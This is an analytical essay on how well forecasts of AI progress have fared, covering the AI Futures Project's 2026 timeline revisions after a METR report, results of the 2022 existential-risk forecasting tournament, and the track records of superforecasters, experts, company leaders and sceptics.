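The August update also clarified that, from then on, the team's dates assumed AI would advance as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, and some of the forecasters had not thought much about the distinction. Small differences between the August dates and earlier ones are therefore hard to interpret.

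### The November change

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecast far more than any previous evidence had. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimates that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup. It combines them to estimate that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

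This 1.7 exceeds the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026 by much more than it seems to, because the 1.7 covers all AI progress and the 1.5 covers only software. If software again provides half of all AI progress, it would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the scenario didn't reach this point until five months later, in roughly spring 2027.

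Even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026. The speedup surprised other informed people too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the team had used, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

The team then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

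| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
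| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| The team's own model, keeping only the runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes no speedup in progress, so if it is right, a SAR could arrive in 2027 even without a runaway loop. Staff reports give the latest date in the table, though staff have tended to exaggerate how much AI helps them.

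All six people who wrote the update concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all office work, would arrive before 2028.

In the update, the team was more confident that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 than it had been in 2025, when 2027 was only the most likely single year. The words "after all" in the update's title wrongly suggest a return to the original prediction. But the milestone is SAR, and a SAR in December 2027 would still be later than in the scenario, where AI passes human level in the middle of that year.

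### How much the new forecast can bear

Most of the change depends on one report whose best evidence Anthropic removed. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI's share stays at 80%, the acceleration attributable to AI is between 1.2 and 2.1 times. If the true figure is at the bottom of this range, Greenblatt's forecast was right and there is little for the older model to explain. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and Cotra, who is very worried by its findings, also wants far more and better evidence.

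When a trusted model gives a result less than a 4% chance, the result may be wrong. Suppose the chance of such a large contribution from AI really was 4%, and that investigators would report one half the time if it existed and one time in ten if it didn't. In 1,000 cases they would correctly report it 20 times and wrongly report it 96 times, so a report like METR's would be right only about one time in six. If the chance should have been 20%, the report would be right more than half the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why anyone who accepts METR's figure of 1.7 must either trust METR's methods a great deal or already doubt the model. The team has reasons for both, since its model is full of guesses and METR saw private data that the model didn't include.

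Using the same model again to get a date of February 2027 is harder to justify. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure corrects the model if its numbers were wrong, but not if its structure was. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The evidence for that is mixed. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. AI has done worse on open-ended work, such as designing tests for METR. Lifland's team also tried requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, which implies slower growth since then, and the dates moved later.

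The other methods don't provide independent confirmation either, because several of them rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, its staff's impressions or its own ratings of how much work AI leads. If Anthropic's models do better on tests than in real research, most of the dates in the table are too early for the same reason. Naam argues that this has already happened with AI 2027, because agents inside OpenAI and Google complete much shorter tasks than the scenario projected. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models. His objection is strongest against the original forecast, which depended on time horizons, and weaker against METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster, whatever their level.

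In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously did, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He takes the METR report as evidence that more capable AI adds more research labour than he had thought. But he thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, so a company could replace all its researchers with AI in 2027 and still see progress level off.

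Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the team has moved in the right direction but too far. He puts SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He also thinks the team should have changed its mind months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been publicly describing the same acceleration. His estimate seems easier to defend than the team's, because much of theirs depends on figures that nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check. The difference is small for most practical purposes, since a government that would prepare for a 60% chance should also prepare for a 40% chance.

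The team wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would leave its forecast untested. Even without a pause, the forecast may be hard to score, because SAR is defined by whether a company would rather keep only its AI researchers or only the best human ones. No company has to make that choice, and one that knew its answer might not announce it.

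## How accurate the forecasts have been

Since 2022, forecasters of nearly every kind have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Superforecasters underestimated it the most, while company leaders more often overestimated it. People who expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now have been right. Nobody can yet score forecasts of catastrophe this century, so these short-term records are useful mainly as a clue to whose long-term judgement deserves trust.

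### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. These 38 were about AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* counts 172 questions in all, apparently because many of the 59 main questions covered several dates.

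AI did better than most participants expected on four tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
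|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |

These Brier scores treat each result as a yes-or-no event that happened. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and both groups did worse than that on all four. The experts thought Olympiad gold was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups gave it such low probabilities that their Brier scores are close.

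The comparison with 50% is a little unfair for the three benchmarks, because participants predicted a score and the institute seems to have worked out afterwards how much probability they had given to a result that high. Even good forecasters are sometimes surprised, but low results should surprise them about as often as high ones, and here every result was high.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering in their own field. Their larger errors about AI must therefore have been roughly offset by smaller errors on other subjects. Climate technology was one of these, because superforecasters expected less change than experts did there, as they had with AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon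 dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

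The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Someone who predicts every year that there will be no nuclear war will have an excellent score until one happens. A good overall score on questions like these is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster would predict a sudden change.

### Other forecasts of AI progress

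Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. Sarma and colleagues describe contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran between 2021 and 2023. AI's scores on benchmarks such as MATH were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated the scores the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had corrected much of their error, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

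In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked twelve of their median dates and found six too early and six too late. The researchers had also given date ranges that they were 90% sure of, and only one outcome fell outside its range, because AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

The forecasts in a more recent survey were unusually accurate on benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through X and its monthly newsletter, to predict what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts.

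| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
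| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were more excited about AI than almost anyone, yet they predicted only about half of the actual revenue. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Their success at forecasting mathematics scores was partly due to lucky timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best had been 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered later knew the score and gave much higher forecasts.

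LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel, started collecting forecasts in the summer of 2025, and its members' forecasts have mostly been too low. One of its questions was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

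### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who writes about AI, reviewed eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In his assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

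He informally compares what each group predicted with what had happened by October 2026, without calculating a Brier score or any other single measure. Several of his comparisons use LEAP's questions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average panellist | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
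| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33%, perhaps because the site keeps changing its problems. By either figure, AI had scored more than twice what the median expert predicted, a year before the forecast date.

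Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

Todd thinks he made two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because the score doubles in both cases. A forecaster who looks only at the two-point gain will see almost no progress.

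His ranking depends on what he chose to measure. Most of his measures are either the revenue of companies that sell AI or benchmarks in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and AI has improved fastest. He does mention the economy, where he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. If he had given the economy as much space as the benchmarks, superforecasters would look considerably better.

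Todd also has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that almost everyone was too cautious supports his position. Concern about bias is reduced because the institute, not Todd, chose LEAP's questions, and because he reports his own failures. For example, he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027, and OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one.

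### Company leaders

Company leaders do worse when reviewers judge only whether a prediction came true on time. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded a collection of public statements and found that most overestimated AI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which Taylor marked as mostly false. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor marked as false in any sense that matters.

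The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled only five predictions by August 2026, and four of them had failed. Musk and Amodei each made one of the failed predictions. Geoffrey Hinton made another, that AI would make radiologists unnecessary by 2021, and OpenAI head Sam Altman made the fourth, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The successful prediction was of the Olympiad gold medal.

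Neither collection is a fair sample, because both underrepresent modest predictions. The Ledger deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and Taylor acknowledges that people who expect a lot from the next year are more likely to make notable predictions about it.

A false prediction can also be useful. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marks this as false, but only nine months after the deadline, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians haven't formally confirmed the proof, and Todd says that could take years. If the proof is correct, McLau was much closer than the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, whose median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054.

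Some bold predictions were right. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models could work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, though only at a 50% success rate.

A proportional delay adds more time when leaders make longer predictions. Todd's rule is that something they expect in six months takes one to three times as long. If the rule also holds for longer forecasts, something they expect in two years could take up to six. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Applying the rule to that forecast gives a range from about 2027 to 2031, which is a long time for a government deciding what to do now. Nobody has checked whether the rule works over such periods.

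Musk's prediction has slipped further than Todd's rule allows. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure." With less than a month of 2026 left, no company has shown that it has such a system.

AI company leaders' recent predictions have been more accurate than those of most people with less to gain. A reader of Todd's original article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, argued that people should trust AI companies about AI no more than tobacco companies about smoking. That is too harsh given the leaders' record, but they still have an incentive to exaggerate, and if progress slowed they would have a strong reason not to say so.

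### Sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI, predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on. Taylor marks this prediction as correct. But when the former Google head Eric Schmidt forecast that July that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

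Sceptics also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thought AI would take one or two years to match the best human forecasters, while the statistician Nate Silver said ten to fifteen. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

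Cowen was therefore much closer than Silver, though AI systems have not clearly beaten people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals did better than every individual AI system.

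Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting has held so far, because AI has matched them but not beaten them. But the prediction looks less safe than it did when they made it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a skilled forecaster withdraws the claim he made a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people. He works with one of the companies that make AI forecasters, but he warns that the results of recent tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

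### Forecasters who changed their minds

Forecasters sometimes move their dates later while AI is ahead of what they will expect a year from then, as Ryan Greenblatt did in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers his probability that AI will fully automate AI research before 2028. He had thought progress in 2025 might be unusually fast, but by the summer he hadn't seen this. Taylor quotes him as expecting time horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years.

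By the next spring he had reversed direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did much better than he expected. He raised his expectations, and Claude Opus 4.6 beat those too. He now put the doubling time during 2025 at about three and a half months.

Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes. But a forecaster who has fully accounted for the last surprise should not be able to guess the direction of the next one, so several surprises in a row in the same direction suggest that the forecaster keeps adjusting too little. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026.

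This doesn't mean that forecasters should always expect more than they do. Open Philanthropy (2023), a study of Metaculus's accuracy on 69 resolved questions about AI, mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 such questions. The earlier analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that the site's users expected AI to progress too quickly. Lowering forecasts to correct for this would have made them worse, because in nearly all the surprises of the following years, AI progressed faster than expected.

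### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, and they also give the lowest estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Those estimates may be too low as well, but the benchmark errors don't prove it.

The tournament's results allow a direct test of this idea and do not support it. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the probabilities they gave for various disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of long-run risk.

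Once real outcomes were available, participants who gave low estimates of extinction from AI were not more accurate either. This weakens the argument that better forecasters worry less, which a reader could have drawn from the very low estimates given by the participants who best predicted each other's answers.

The test might still have missed a real connection. With so few questions, a participant's score depends partly on luck, which tends to weaken the measured correlation. If people's scores on one set of 38 questions had a correlation of only 0.25 with their scores on another such set, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry about AI would show up as about 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. Among 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation that large. The result is therefore also compatible with a modest link in either direction.

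On the AI questions alone, the experts clearly did better, giving the four outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, so multiplying these ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, overstates the evidence. All four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who had foreseen it would have done well on all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

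How the benchmark results change a reader's estimate of risk depends on where she starts. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. A reader who trusts the groups equally gets an average of 1.7%. If she trusts the experts three times as much, she gets 2.3%. Even if she trusts them 65 times as much, she gets just under 3%, because a weighted average can't exceed the higher estimate. She might instead decide that both estimates are too low, since both groups underestimated AI, but the benchmark results don't show by how much.

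Benchmarks also mostly help estimate the chance that very capable AI arrives, not the chance that it then causes a disaster. Even when both groups assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the superforecasters were completely wrong about when AGI will arrive.

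The error could also affect estimates of the chance of disaster, if AI that arrives sooner leaves people less time to prepare. LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe this century five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. This is the best reason to think that the superforecasters' record on benchmarks should count against their estimates of risk.

Forecasts about the effects of AI have erred in both directions. People underestimated its revenue and, slightly, its use at work. AI Digest's forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" in 2025, and it did. That rating is the company's judgement of what its models might help someone do, and doesn't measure actual harm. The same forecasters overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. Brundage thought that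 AI capable of causing billions of dollars of damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive in 2025, but Taylor found no strong sign that it had. No known incident had done that much harm by December 2026, though such AI may exist for some time before anyone misuses it.

The forecasters in AI Digest's survey predicted benchmarks well, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI found that those who expected such AI by 2030 were very slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AI to take decades to replace workers, if they think the benchmarks leave out most of what makes work hard.

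AI forecasters may eventually provide a larger record. Their makers can test thousands of forecasts without waiting, by giving an AI only the information available before a past date and asking it what will happen next. But Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody knows how quickly AI's skill declines on less ordinary questions, such as conditional ones. Past data also contain no example of the most important event, human extinction, so an AI that gave it a 0% chance every year would have a perfect score.

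More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought it unlikely. Neither result would show how AGI affects people.
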